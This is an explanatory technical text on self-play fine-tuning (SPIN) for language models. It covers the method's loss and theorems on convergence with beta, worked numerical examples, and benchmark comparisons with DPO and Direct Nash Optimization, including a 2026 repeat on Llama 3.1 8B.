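The score of a response is now its implicit reward, with the opponent as the reference model. Choosing a main player means choosing the parameters $\theta$ of a language model. Substituting this score into the formula for the best opponent gives

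$$\pi_t(y\mid x)\,e^{\log(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_t(y\mid x))}=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

These probabilities already sum to one, so no normaliser is needed. The best new opponent is the same language model that defines the main player, so updating the opponent only requires copying its parameters. A tutorial by Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, likewise explains that the restriction ties the scores to the available language models so that one of them can always be the best opponent.

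The whole iteration then comes down to minimising one loss:

$$L_{\text{SPIN}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\ell\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)}{\pi_t(y'\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. The current model writes a response to every prompt in the training set.
2. Each response becomes the rejected half of a preference pair, with the dataset response as the chosen half.
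3. A copy of the current model trains on these pairs to minimise the loss, while a frozen copy supplies the probabilities $\pi_t$.
4. The trained copy becomes the current model.

In the code that Chen and colleagues released, the model generates all of an iteration's samples before training on them begins. As training updates the model, the samples therefore become slightly out of date.

For the question about commuters in Southampton, let $\beta=0.1$. When training starts, the policy equals $\pi_t$, so both log ratios are zero and the loss for the pair is $\log 2\approx 0.693$. Suppose training raises the log-probability of the dataset response about buses by 5 and lowers that of the answer with invented percentages by 3. The margin between the two scores is then $0.1\times(5+3)=0.8$, and the loss is $\log(1+e^{-0.8})\approx 0.371$. The dataset response is now about 148 times as probable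 as before, and the other answer about one-twentieth as probable. If both are 50 tokens long, each token has become on average about 10% more probable in the dataset response and 6% less probable in the other answer.

The next iteration starts without this margin because the trained model becomes the new reference, which returns both log ratios to zero. The model also writes a new answer about Southampton, and the loss for the new pair starts at 0.693 again.

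### How SPIN differs from DPO

When SPIN uses the logistic loss, its formula is the same as DPO's, with the previous policy as the reference model. The documentation of verl, a software library for training language models, describes the two losses as equivalent. Chen and colleagues still call the methods fundamentally different, citing where the pairs come from, the repeated iterations and the choice of loss.

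The most important difference between SPIN and DPO is the source of the pairs. In DPO, an annotator has compared the two responses, and the Bradley-Terry model links that choice to a hidden reward. SPIN's labels record only which response came from the dataset, so the method needs good dataset responses but no theory of how people choose. Zeng and colleagues call it reasonable to always treat the demonstration as the preferred response in training, on the assumption that the expert data are of high quality.

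Basic DPO trains once, against a fixed reference model. SPIN resets the reference at every iteration, so the KL penalty limits how far the model moves within each iteration, but no penalty keeps the final model close to the one that training started from. Alami and colleagues proposed a mixed reference model for this reason. In practice the two methods differ less, since developers also run DPO in rounds, as Meta did for Llama 3.

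The derivation of SPIN also permits losses other than the logistic loss. Chen and colleagues list the hinge loss $\max(0,1-z)$, the exponential loss $e^{-z}$ and the linear loss $1-z$, and their first theorem covers all of them. DPO's loss is logistic because DPO is derived from the Bradley-Terry model, which is itself logistic. The SPIN experiments all used the logistic loss, so they do not show whether a different loss would improve results.

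### Where training stops

By the first theorem, if the current policy already matches the dataset's distribution, leaving it unchanged minimises the SPIN loss for any $\beta$. The theorem assumes that some setting of the parameters reproduces that distribution exactly, and that the loss is convex and decreasing, with a negative slope at zero.

The proof uses symmetry. When the two distributions are the same, a pair with $a$ as the dataset response and $b$ as the own sample is exactly as likely as the reverse. The labels are coin flips. If the model separates $a$ from $b$ by a margin $m$, it therefore incurs the loss $\ell(m)$ half the time and $\ell(-m)$ the other half. For a convex loss,

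$$\tfrac12\ell(m)+\tfrac12\ell(-m)\;\ge\;\ell(0)$$

With the margin of 0.8 from the worked example, the two losses are 0.371 and 1.171. Their average is 0.771, which is higher than the 0.693 the model gets when it doesn't separate the responses. No update lowers the average loss below 0.693, so it is best to leave the model unchanged.

Conversely, the theorem shows that if the policy does not match the dataset's distribution, then for some value of $\beta$ leaving the policy unchanged does not minimise the loss. To prove this, Chen and colleagues set the policy equal to the dataset's distribution and examine how the loss changes as $\beta$ rises from zero. The initial slope is $\ell'(0)$ multiplied by the sum of the two KL divergences between policy and dataset, one in each direction. The sum is positive whenever the distributions differ, and $\ell'(0)$ is negative, so for a small enough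 $\beta$ changing the policy in this way lowers the loss.

Both halves of the theorem describe averages over unlimited data. In a real training set, the Southampton prompt comes with one dataset response and one response from the model, and the same pair never appears with the labels swapped. A large model can keep widening the margin on that pair even if the two sources have become indistinguishable overall. Which response came from the dataset is then random, and the effects of that randomness cancel only across many prompts, to the extent that the model treats similar responses alike.

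The theorem also does not address the quality of the dataset's responses. If they are mediocre, SPIN trains the model to reproduce that mediocrity, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed target limits performance.

### How far one iteration moves the model

The second theorem gives the result of an iteration exactly, for the logistic loss. If training reaches the global minimum and the language model can represent the answer, the new policy is

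$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The proof first finds the best main player when its form is unrestricted, which is $\log(p_{\text{data}}/\pi_t)$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Ma and colleagues later obtained the same result for reward models trained on a preset ranking. Setting SPIN's score equal to this expression and solving for the policy gives the formula. Responses that are more common in the dataset than in the policy's output gain probability relative to those that are less common.

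Chen and colleagues conclude that the process naturally converges to the dataset's distribution, but their formula supports this only for some values of $\beta$. Suppose there are only two possible responses, and the model writes $a$ with probability 0.8 and $b$ with probability 0.2, while each makes up half the dataset. With $\beta=1$, the formula gives weights of $0.8\times(0.5/0.8)=0.5$ and $0.2\times(0.5/0.2)=0.5$, so the model reaches the dataset's distribution in one iteration. With other values of $\beta$, that iteration undershoots or overshoots the dataset's distribution.

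The general rule follows from the theorem in two lines, though Chen and colleagues do not state it. Let $g_t$ be the gap between the model's log-odds and the dataset's:

$$g_t=\log\frac{\pi_t(a)}{\pi_t(b)}-\log\frac{p_{\text{data}}(a)}{p_{\text{data}}(b)}$$

Taking the logarithm of the update formula for $a$ and subtracting the same expression for $b$ cancels the normaliser and leaves

$$\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(a)}{\pi_{t+1}(b)}=\log\frac{\pi_t(a)}{\pi_t(b)}-\frac{1}{\beta}\,g_t\qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad g_{t+1}=\Big(1-\frac1\beta\Big)g_t$$

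Each exact iteration multiplies the gap by $1-1/\beta$. In the example the gap starts at $\log 4\approx 1.39$.

| $\beta$ | Gap multiplied by | Model's new probabilities for $a$ and $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.752 and 0.248 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.667 and 0.333 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 0.2 and 0.8 |
| 0.1 | −9 | 0.000004 and 0.999996 |

With $\beta=2$ the gap halves. With $\beta$ between 0.5 and 1, the model overshoots but still converges. With $\beta=0.5$ the gap changes sign but keeps its size, so the model would swing between (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8) forever. With $\beta$ below 0.5, every iteration would move the model further from the dataset.

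Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) proved a related result for any number of responses in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*. When $\beta$ is at least 1, each exact iteration multiplies the KL divergence from the dataset to the policy by at most $1-1/\beta$. Their proof does not cover smaller values of $\beta$.

The overshoot happens because $\beta$ does not affect how well the main player has to separate the responses. For any $\beta$, the best scores for $a$ and $b$ in the example differ by 1.39, and the lowest possible loss is about 0.597. But the score is $\beta$ times a log ratio, so a smaller $\beta$ requires a larger change in the probabilities to produce the same score. With $\beta=0.1$, the log-odds have to move by 13.9, ten times the distance to the dataset's distribution.

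Chen and colleagues used $\beta=0.1$ for the first three of their four iterations and 5.0 for the last. Taken literally, their theorem implies that the first iteration would wreck the model and the next two would make it worse. The benchmark scores rose instead, so training must have stopped far short of the exact minimum.

There are good reasons to expect this. The researchers trained for only two passes over the data in each iteration, at a low learning rate of at most $5\times10^{-7}$. The exact minimum is defined over every response the model could write, but training uses only one or two of the model's own samples per prompt. On those pairs alone the loss may have no minimum, because widening the margin always lowers it slightly, so the result depends on when training stops. Although the theorem is therefore a good guide to the direction of an iteration, it predicts the size poorly,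 because in practice the learning rate and the number of passes also limit it, along with $\beta$.

### Results on a 7-billion-parameter model

The experiments started from zephyr-7b-sft-full, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that Hugging Face had fine-tuned on about 200,000 conversations from the UltraChat dataset. Chen and colleagues randomly chose 50,000 of these conversations and used only the first prompt and response from each. From the second iteration onwards, they also kept the previous iteration's pairs, which doubled the training set to 100,000.

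The four iterations, numbered 0 to 3, took about 36 hours on eight A100 GPUs. Generating the samples took about six of those hours.

The main measure was the Open LLM Leaderboard, a set of six tests run by Hugging Face. They cover science (ARC), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), common sense (Winogrande and HellaSwag), school mathematics (GSM8K) and knowledge of many academic subjects (MMLU).

| Test | Starting model (SFT) | One more epoch of SFT | DPO on GPT-4-labelled pairs | SPIN, iteration 0 | SPIN, iteration 1 | SPIN, iteration 2 | SPIN, iteration 3 |
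|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 60.41 | 57.76 | 63.65 | 63.40 | 65.19 | 65.96 | 65.87 |
| TruthfulQA | 43.73 | 44.39 | 55.19 | 49.18 | 55.17 | 54.91 | 54.90 |
| Winogrande | 74.19 | 75.77 | 72.61 | 72.69 | 72.30 | 73.56 | 73.72 |
| GSM8K | 26.76 | 25.85 | 33.43 | 35.10 | 35.78 | 38.06 | 38.97 |
| HellaSwag | 82.85 | 81.69 | 84.44 | 84.38 | 84.96 | 85.41 | 85.54 |
| MMLU | 60.92 | 57.89 | 58.52 | 60.03 | 59.34 | 59.93 | 59.99 |
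| Average | 58.14 | 57.23 | 61.31 | 60.80 | 62.12 | 62.97 | 63.16 |

The average rose by 5.02 points. GSM8K rose by 12.2 points and TruthfulQA by 11.2, together more than three-quarters of the total gain, while Winogrande and MMLU fell slightly. SPIN adds no new facts, so it is unsurprising that it did not improve the model's broad knowledge. The mathematics gain is harder to explain, but most of it came in the first iteration, and a model can score better on such problems by setting out its working and final answer more reliably.

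All of these tests except GSM8K are multiple-choice, so they are weak measures of the open-ended answers that SPIN trains a model to give. MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 scores a model's replies in short conversations out of 10, tests such answers more directly. The model's score rose from 5.94 to 6.46, 6.65 and 6.78 over the first three iterations, passing the 6.57 of Vicuna, a 13-billion-parameter chat model. On four further tests of reasoning and science, three scores rose by 1.6 to 3.2 points and one fell by 1.6.

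The leaderboard gains shrank with each iteration, from 2.66 points to 1.32, 0.85 and 0.19. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was reaching its limit, which the fixed-point theorem would predict. But they also cut the peak learning rate to a fifth for iterations 2 and 3, and raised $\beta$ fiftyfold for iteration 3. With $\beta=5$, a pair whose log ratios differ by 1 has a margin of 5 and almost no further influence on training, whereas with $\beta=0.1$ the log ratios would have to differ by 50 to reach that margin. The last iteration could hardly have moved the model far, so its small gain is weak evidence that the model had nothing left to learn.

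### Comparison with more supervised fine-tuning

One more epoch of SFT on the full 200,000 conversations lowered the average score from 58.14 to 57.23. In a separate run that started from the original Mistral model, second and third epochs of SFT added less than one point. SPIN, by contrast, improved the model with as few as 14,000 pairs, and improved it more with 26,000 and 50,000.

This is a cleaner comparison than the one for APO because the starting model had already trained on every dataset response that SPIN used. Any gain from SPIN therefore came from the model's own samples and the different loss. The APO baselines were not trained on the GPT-4 responses, so the extra data could explain most of APO's gain.

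It is not obvious why that should help so much, because at the start of each iteration the two methods pull the model in the same direction. When all margins are zero, the average gradient of the SPIN loss is

$$\nabla L_{\text{SPIN}}=-\frac{\beta}{2}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\text{data}}}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_t}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)\big]\Big)$$

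The second average is zero at this point because the policy still equals $\pi_t$. A model's probabilities sum to one, so no change to the policy can raise the average log-probability of its own samples to first order. This leaves the SFT gradient multiplied by $\beta/2$. Any difference between the methods must therefore come from later steps or from training on a finite number of samples. Once the policy has moved, the samples from $\pi_t$ affect the average gradient, and pairs that the model already separates widely get less weight. SFT keeps raising the probability of every dataset response, including those the model already favours.

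### Comparison with DPO

Hugging Face had also trained the same starting model with DPO, on about 62,000 preference pairs judged by GPT-4. This model averaged 61.31 on the leaderboard. SPIN's average was close to that after its first iteration and higher after its second, although no annotator had compared SPIN's pairs.

The result is impressive for a method that needs no new data, but it does not show that the preset ranking is as good as GPT-4's judgement. DPO used one round of training on a fixed set of pairs, most of them written by other models, while SPIN used up to four rounds on fresh samples. A fairer comparison would have been with DPO trained on fresh samples judged by GPT-4. GSM8K alone accounts for half of SPIN's final lead of 1.85 points. Later re-implementations by other groups have scored SPIN lower.

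SPIN had not taught the model everything it could learn from the preference pairs. When Chen and colleagues applied DPO with the same 62,000 pairs to the model from SPIN's last iteration, TruthfulQA rose from 54.90 to 60.07 and Winogrande from 73.72 to 78.06. They give the new leaderboard average as 64.05, but the six scores they list average 64.74. Using the higher figure, DPO added about 1.6 points after SPIN, half of what it added to the original model. The model seems to learn some of the same things from both methods, but a developer with preference pairs still has reason to use both.

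### More iterations or more epochs

Chen and colleagues tested whether SPIN's loss could produce the same gains without newly generated pairs by training iteration 0 on the first batch for additional epochs. Most of the improvement came in the first two epochs, and later ones added little. Even the longest run did not reach the score of iteration 1. The extra epochs did no harm, even though the loss always rewards a wider margin.

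This supports the argument that preference pairs go stale. However, a new iteration also resets the reference model, which allows the policy to move further from where it started, and this one doubled the number of pairs. A run that reset the reference but kept the old samples would have shown how much the new samples contributed.

The researchers' published examples show that the iterations fixed some errors but not others. One prompt includes directions to a street address in Bonn, mentions a lecture hall at the old site of the Mathematical Institute, and asks whether the two places are the same. The starting model and the model after iteration 0 wrongly answered yes, while the models after iterations 1 and 2 correctly answered no.

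Another prompt asks how the economic growth of Horsham, an English town, compares with that of its neighbours. The dataset response says that it has no access to the latest data and suggests where to look. In this case the model had clearly learned the dataset's opening, since it began with a similar disclaimer after every iteration, but it had not learned to withhold figures it may not have. Its answer from iteration 2 cited a 2019 report by the accountancy firm PwC, with a growth forecast of 2.3% a year for Horsham and 2.8% for the region. The researchers do not say whether such a report exists.

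### Who wrote the dataset responses

OpenAI's ChatGPT, not humans, wrote the dataset responses in SPIN's main experiments, although Chen and colleagues refer throughout to human-annotated data and present SPIN as a contest between a model's responses and those of humans. The responses came from UltraChat, a set of about 1.47 million conversations that Ding, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations*. They built it by connecting two copies of ChatGPT, one playing the user and the other the assistant. ChatGPT also wrote most of the opening questions, some of them about passages taken from the web, and they describe the conversations as involving no human queries.

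Chen and colleagues state in their description of the data that OpenAI's models produced UltraChat, so a stronger model wrote the chosen response in every pair. Their claim that SPIN needs no feedback from stronger models is correct in the sense that no stronger model judged the pairs. The experiments show that a 7-billion-parameter model can learn to imitate ChatGPT better than it did after SFT alone. This makes the experiments similar to the distillation experiments of Ye and colleagues. They do not test whether SPIN can bring a model up to the level of human writers.

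Human responses might be a better target for the model. But they are also more varied, and a language model may match another language model's output more easily than that of many different people. In that case, the assumption behind both theorems, that the model can represent the dataset's distribution, would be less realistic for human data. The preset ranking would also give the model more superficial signs of authorship to learn from.

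The starting model's earlier training on UltraChat probably helped. It had already picked up much of ChatGPT's format and tone, so there were fewer irrelevant differences the model could learn to lower the contrastive loss. This may be why SPIN worked, while D'Oosterlinck and colleagues saw scores fall when they applied DPO to similar pairs. Their model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had not first trained on the GPT-4-turbo responses and was stronger to begin with.

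Developers have also combined SPIN's pairs with other preference data. Abe, Chubachi and colleagues (2024), in *PLaMo-100B*, describe a 100-billion-parameter model for Japanese and English that the company Preferred Elements trained from scratch. After SFT, they ran two stages of DPO on three datasets: public preference data, the model's own responses ranked by a reward model or a judge model, and pairs made with SPIN's rule. They avoided the output of proprietary models such as GPT-4, so their dataset responses did not come from OpenAI. The model's score on a Japanese version of MT-Bench rose from 5.47 before SFT to 7.78 at the end. They did not train a version without the SPIN pairs, so it is unclear how much those pairs contributed.

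## Direct Nash Optimization (2024) and its 2026 repeat: should the dataset response always win?

SPIN's loss depends only on which response came from the dataset, so training treats the model's own response as the worse of the two even when it is better. In *Direct Nash Optimization*, Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024) object that SPIN and APO make "a very limiting assumption", namely that the teacher (the model that wrote the dataset responses) is better than the student (the policy in training), whatever an annotator would say. They tested the assumption by training one model under three rules for choosing the winner of each pair. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on another model in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*.

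The objection applies more strongly to SPIN than to APO. The human preference pairs in *Adversarial Preference Optimization* can partly correct the preset ranking, whereas SPIN has no second source of information about quality.

### Two responses, of quality 9 and 6

Suppose that a prompt has only two possible responses, which a careful reader would rate 9 and 6 out of 10. The model writes the better one 80% of the time, so its average quality is 8.4. The dataset contains each response half the time, for an average of 7.5. SPIN takes one response from each source, which gives four kinds of pair:

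| Dataset response (labelled better) | Own sample (labelled worse) | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 40% |
| 9 | 6 | 10% |
| 6 | 9 | 40% |
| 6 | 6 | 10% |

In half of the pairs, both responses are the same, so their scores cancel and the pair has no effect on training. In four out of five of the remaining pairs, the label favours the worse response.

The update rule that Chen and colleagues derived lowers the probability of the better response, because that response is more common in the model's outputs than in the dataset. With $\beta=1$, one exact iteration takes the model to the dataset's 50/50 split, and its average quality falls from 8.4 to 7.5. With $\beta=2$, the average falls to 8.0 in the first iteration and then towards 7.5 in later ones. An annotator would choose the better response in every pair where the two differ, and training on those labels would move the average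 towards 9.

SPIN's update doesn't use the ratings of 9 and 6. If they were swapped, so that the model wrote the worse response 80% of the time, SPIN would change the probabilities in the same way, and the average rating would rise from 6.6 to 7.5.

### The case for the preset ranking

SPIN's labels correctly record which response came from the dataset, so no pairs are mislabelled if the developer wants the model to write like the dataset. The objection is to that goal, since developers usually want good responses and use the dataset to get them.

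Even then, the dataset response does not have to be better in every pair. For an exact iteration with $\beta=1$, the change in average quality is

$$\sum_y \big(p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)-\pi_t(y\mid x)\big)\,q(x,y)$$

where $q(x,y)$ is the quality of a response. This is the dataset's average quality minus the model's. In the swapped example, one in five of the pairs that affect training still has the wrong label, but the model improves because the dataset is better on average.

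The dataset response is usually better than the model's at the start of training, as Chen and colleagues noticed with their starting model. In the experiments of Rosset and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo gave the dataset responses an average of 4.99 points out of 6 before any training, and the model's own samples 3.46. Always ranking the dataset response first becomes a problem later, because the ranking relies on this gap and successful training closes it.

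The alternative is also expensive. In each of the six iterations of their largest experiment, Rosset and colleagues spent about $34,000 on having GPT-4 rate responses to 100,000 prompts, compared with about $6,000 on generating the model's samples. SPIN would have avoided the rating cost, but not the cost of obtaining the dataset responses.

### Three rules for choosing the winner

Direct Nash Optimization (DNO) comes from research on preferences that a single score cannot represent. People may prefer response A to B, B to C, and C to A, and no set of rewards can fit all three preferences. DNO therefore aims for a Nash equilibrium, which here means a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. The version that Rosset and colleagues ran is a form of iterative DPO. It has the same loss as the logistic version of SPIN, but the two methods differ in how they choose the pairs.

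Each iteration of their main experiment worked as follows:

1. The current model wrote five responses to each of about 20,000 prompts. GPT-4 Turbo supplied a sixth, which served as the dataset response.
2. GPT-4 Turbo rated all six side by side, from 0 to 6 points, for relevance, completeness, correctness and concision.
3. A response with 5 or 6 points could be the chosen half of a pair. The rejected half had to score at least 2 points lower, or 1 point lower if the chosen response was the model's own.
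4. The model trained on these pairs for at most one pass, with the previous policy as the reference model. A sample of pairs from earlier iterations, at most 30% of the previous iteration's and 15% of the one before, went into the training set as well.

Step 3 used a relaxed margin to accommodate samples from the model being trained, because GPT-4 Turbo rarely scored its own responses below 5 points.

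The prompts came from UltraFeedback, the public collection that also supplied the preference pairs for the DPO model in the SPIN experiments. The researchers split it into three parts and used a new part in each iteration. They started from Orca-2.5, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that Microsoft had fine-tuned to follow instructions.

They compared this full rule with two others. Under SPIN's preset ranking, the dataset response beat all five of the model's own samples without any rating. Under a restrictive rule, GPT-4 Turbo rated the responses, but the researchers kept only the pairs in which the dataset response won by the required margin. This removes the pairs in which GPT-4 Turbo preferred the model's own sample, but the model's samples can still never win.

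### Results on AlpacaEval 2.0

The main test was AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's responses to 805 prompts with GPT-4 Turbo's own. A score of 50% means the judge rates the two models equally. The length-controlled win rate adjusts for the judge's bias toward longer answers.

| Training | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
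| Starting model | 6.99% | 10.76% | 1,174 |
| SFT on GPT-4 Turbo's responses | 7.96% | 11.62% | 1,420 |
| DPO on fixed pairs | 18.22% | 19.49% | 1,884 |
| SPIN | 16.13% | 16.18% | 1,922 |
| Restrictive rule | 19.21% | 21.61% | 1,795 |
| Full rule | 24.97% | 22.59% | 2,228 |

SPIN more than doubled the starting model's raw win rate, while four epochs of SFT on GPT-4 Turbo's responses added only a point. This supports Chen and colleagues' finding that training a model against its own samples gets more out of the same responses than further SFT does. The model learned even though the dataset response was always ranked as the winner.

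However, both rules that used ratings did better than SPIN, and so did ordinary DPO on a fixed set of pairs that GPT-4 had judged. In the original SPIN experiments, by contrast, SPIN overtook DPO on the Open LLM Leaderboard. The DPO run had some advantages, since it used only pairs with a wide difference in rating and made four passes through the whole collection, whereas SPIN went through each third of the prompts once. Even so, in this experiment DPO did better with GPT-4's judgements of old responses from other models than SPIN did with fresh responses and no judgements.

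Rosset and colleagues concluded that it is imperative to let the student win. Their raw win rates support this, as the full rule beat the restrictive one, which never lets the student win, by 5.8 points. On the length-controlled measure, the difference was 1.0 point, too small to mean much on 805 prompts. The restrictive rule alone accounted for 5.4 of the 6.4 points gained over SPIN on that measure. After adjusting for length, the experiment provides good evidence for checking whether the dataset response deserves to win, but only weak support for training on pairs in which it loses.

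The two rules also differ in more than whether the dataset response must always win. Over three iterations, the full rule produced about 214,000 new pairs and the restrictive rule about 70,000. About 100,000 of the full rule's pairs compared two of the model's own samples. A run that added only those pairs to the restrictive rule would have separated their effect from the effect of letting samples beat the dataset response.

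### How often the own sample was better

The ratings show that the assumption behind the preset ranking weakened quickly. The table describes the responses the model wrote at the start of each iteration of the full method, before training on them.

| | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating of own samples | 3.46 | 4.61 | 5.25 |
| Average rating of dataset responses | 4.99 | 4.62 | 4.59 |
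| Own samples that beat the dataset response, out of five | 0.49 | 1.22 | 1.90 |
| New pairs: dataset response beats own sample | 30,700 | 20,300 | 7,100 |
| New pairs: own sample beats dataset response | 4,200 | 19,400 | 32,400 |
| New pairs: one own sample beats another | 25,900 | 62,900 | 10,900 |

After one round of training, the two averages were already equal. By this annotator's ratings, a method that only matched the dataset could not have raised average quality any further. Pairs in which one of the model's own samples beat the dataset response made up 64% of all new pairs in the third iteration, up from 7% in the first.

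The 64% figure overstates how often the preset ranking would have been wrong, because the required margin was smaller when one of the model's own samples won. Judging by the number of wins per prompt, which is a better guide, the preset ranking would have contradicted the annotator on about 10% of pairs in the first iteration, 24% in the second and 38% in the third. The dataset response did not win all the remaining pairs, because some were ties.

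Rosset and colleagues also report that in the last iteration under the restrictive rule, only 9,900 pairs qualified as wins for the dataset response, whereas SPIN would have created about 100,000 pairs from the same prompts. To qualify, the dataset response needed at least 5 points and a lead of at least 2. In that run, an average of 1.31 of the model's own samples per prompt beat the dataset response, or about 26,000 pairs. The other 63,000 or so were ties, narrow leads, or cases where the dataset response scored too low to qualify, so the comparison doesn't show that 90% of SPIN's pairs had the wrong label.

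Pairs of responses that are close in quality can hurt training even when an annotator has chosen the winner. In a separate experiment with DPO, the researchers trained once on all 63,000 annotator-labelled UltraFeedback pairs and once on the 42,000 with a clear difference in rating. The smaller set gave a raw win rate of 11.6%, against 9.6% for the full set. Some of SPIN's disadvantage against the restrictive rule could therefore come from pairs too close for the model to learn much from, rather than from pairs with the wrong winner.

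The annotator's standards may have shifted too. The average rating of the dataset responses fell from 4.99 to 4.59, although GPT-4 Turbo had written them in advance, independently of the model in training. The researchers were unsure whether this drop was harmless. Each iteration used different prompts, and the later ones may have been harder. The annotator also rated all six responses together, so a good response may have looked worse beside better ones.

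### Other benchmarks give a mixed picture

On MT-Bench, SPIN scored 7.55 out of 10, the full rule 7.48, the restrictive rule 7.46 and the starting model 6.88. The test has only 80 questions, so the order of the three trained models means little, but the scores show no sign that the preset ranking hurt performance.

The two benchmarks disagreed elsewhere as well. When the researchers retrained the starting model on the combined pairs from all three iterations of DNO, the raw win rate on AlpacaEval dropped to 18.28%, while the MT-Bench score rose to 7.70, the highest in the comparison. In their largest experiment, with about ten times as many prompts, the length-controlled win rate reached 33.05%, but the MT-Bench score finished at 6.97, barely above where it started. They trust AlpacaEval more because it has ten times as many prompts as MT-Bench. It is also the test most like the training,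 because GPT-4 Turbo compares responses with one another in both.

The Open LLM Leaderboard tests do not depend on a judge model. Here the most striking result is in mathematics (GSM8K):

| Test | Starting model | SPIN | Full rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 63.5% | 44.8% | 54.2% |
| ARC | 60.9% | 66.8% | 67.2% |
| HellaSwag | 81.8% | 86.2% | 85.2% |
| MMLU | 61.4% | 62.3% | 62.2% |
| TruthfulQA | 48.9% | 60.1% | 60.6% |
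| Winogrande | 73.8% | 75.9% | 75.3% |
| Average | 65.2% | 66.0% | 67.5% |

SPIN lost 18.7 points on GSM8K, twice as many as the full rule. The two scored about the same on the other five tests, with SPIN ahead on three, so the full rule's lead in the average comes entirely from mathematics. Still, among results that don't rely on GPT-4 as a judge, this is the best evidence against the preset ranking.

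The full rule also lost 9.3 points, so wrong labels cannot be the only cause. In the original SPIN experiments, by contrast, GSM8K rose by 12.2 points from only 26.8%. Orca-2.5 was already much better at such problems and had more to lose from training on general prompts. The training may also have disrupted the model more, because Rosset and colleagues used a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$ in most experiments, a hundred times the highest rate that Chen and colleagues used.

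### The repeat on Llama 3.1 8B

Tsai and colleagues at Synopsys, a chip-design software company, rebuilt DNO from its published description. They ran their experiments in the second half of 2024 and published them in November 2026. GPT-4o replaced GPT-4 Turbo for writing the dataset responses and rating the candidates, and also judged the results on AlpacaEval's prompts. Their comparison of rules started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a stronger model than Orca-2.5.

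The table gives win rates against GPT-4o and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 after three iterations. "LC" stands for length-controlled.

| Rule | LC, against GPT-4o | Raw, against GPT-4o | LC, against older GPT-4 | Raw, against older GPT-4 | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.71% | 35.51% | 49.64% | 62.19% | 2,237 |
| Dataset response always wins (SPIN-style) | 35.17% | 41.99% | 50.30% | 66.81% | 3,207 |
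| Restrictive rule | 37.98% | 38.62% | 60.16% | 60.51% | 4,802 |
| Full rule without dataset responses | 36.97% | 40.91% | 55.36% | 66.15% | 2,648 |
| Full rule | 43.90% | 41.77% | 69.46% | 64.21% | 5,324 |

On the length-controlled measure, the three rules finished in the same order as in the original study, but letting the model's own sample win made a bigger difference this time. Against GPT-4o, the restrictive rule scored 2.8 points higher than the SPIN-style rule, and the full rule scored another 5.9 points higher.

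Tsai and colleagues also ran an experiment that helps with the question the original study left open. They generated only one sample per prompt, so no pair could contain two of the model's own samples, and the procedure selected 6,733 pairs instead of 68,524. The length-controlled win rate was 44.90%, slightly higher than with five samples. Neither the number of pairs nor the comparisons among the model's own samples can therefore explain the full rule's advantage over the restrictive one. The restrictive rule would have excluded 2,708 of the 6,733 pairs because the model's sample beat the dataset response.

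On raw win rates, however, the SPIN-style rule in the 2026 repeat matched the full rule against GPT-4o and beat it by 2.6 points against the older GPT-4. In the original study, by contrast, letting the student win gave a large advantage on raw win rates and almost none after adjusting for length. The two studies therefore agree on the order of the rules only when they adjust for length, and they disagree about which step produces most of the gain.

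In the repeat, the adjustment lowered the SPIN-style rule's win rate against GPT-4o by 6.8 points but raised the full rule's by 2.1. This is strange because the full rule produced much longer responses, which one would expect to lose more from the adjustment. A few extremely long responses may have distorted it. In another run of the full method, about 5% of responses reached or nearly reached the limit of 4,096 tokens, and the average length was 3,786 characters, compared with a median of 2,796. Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check whether the adjustment works for responses this long, and their study's case for the full rule depends on the adjustment.

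### The dataset response as a competitor

The repeat also tested training without dataset responses, so that the model's own samples competed only with one another. The length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o fell from 43.90% to 36.97%, close to the 35.17% for the SPIN-style rule. In this experiment, making the dataset response always win worked no better than leaving it out and rating only the model's own samples. The large gain came from including the dataset response among the candidates and letting the annotator decide. The raw win rates again hardly changed, so the same doubt about the length adjustment applies.

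Keeping older pairs mattered about as much as the choice of winner. When Tsai and colleagues removed the pairs carried over from earlier iterations in a run that began with SFT, the length-controlled win rate was 35.00%, against 44.92% in a matching run that kept them. The raw win rate was 41.61%, against 45.14%. They suggest that the model may return to behaviours that earlier pairs had penalised, much as Ma and colleagues found that a discriminator can forget earlier faults. SPIN's original recipe partly guards against this by keeping the previous iteration's pairs.

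### Limits of the two comparisons

Tsai and colleagues trained each configuration once, so they could not measure how much results vary between runs. Four runs of the full rule, with one, three, five and seven samples from the model per prompt, scored between 43.90% and 45.96% after adjusting for length. This makes it less likely that the 8.7-point gap between the full rule and the SPIN-style rule is due to chance. But when they ran the full rule with separate scripts and a cap on training steps, it scored only 37.72%, slightly below the restrictive rule in the main comparison, so implementation details can evidently matter as much as the rule for choosing winners.

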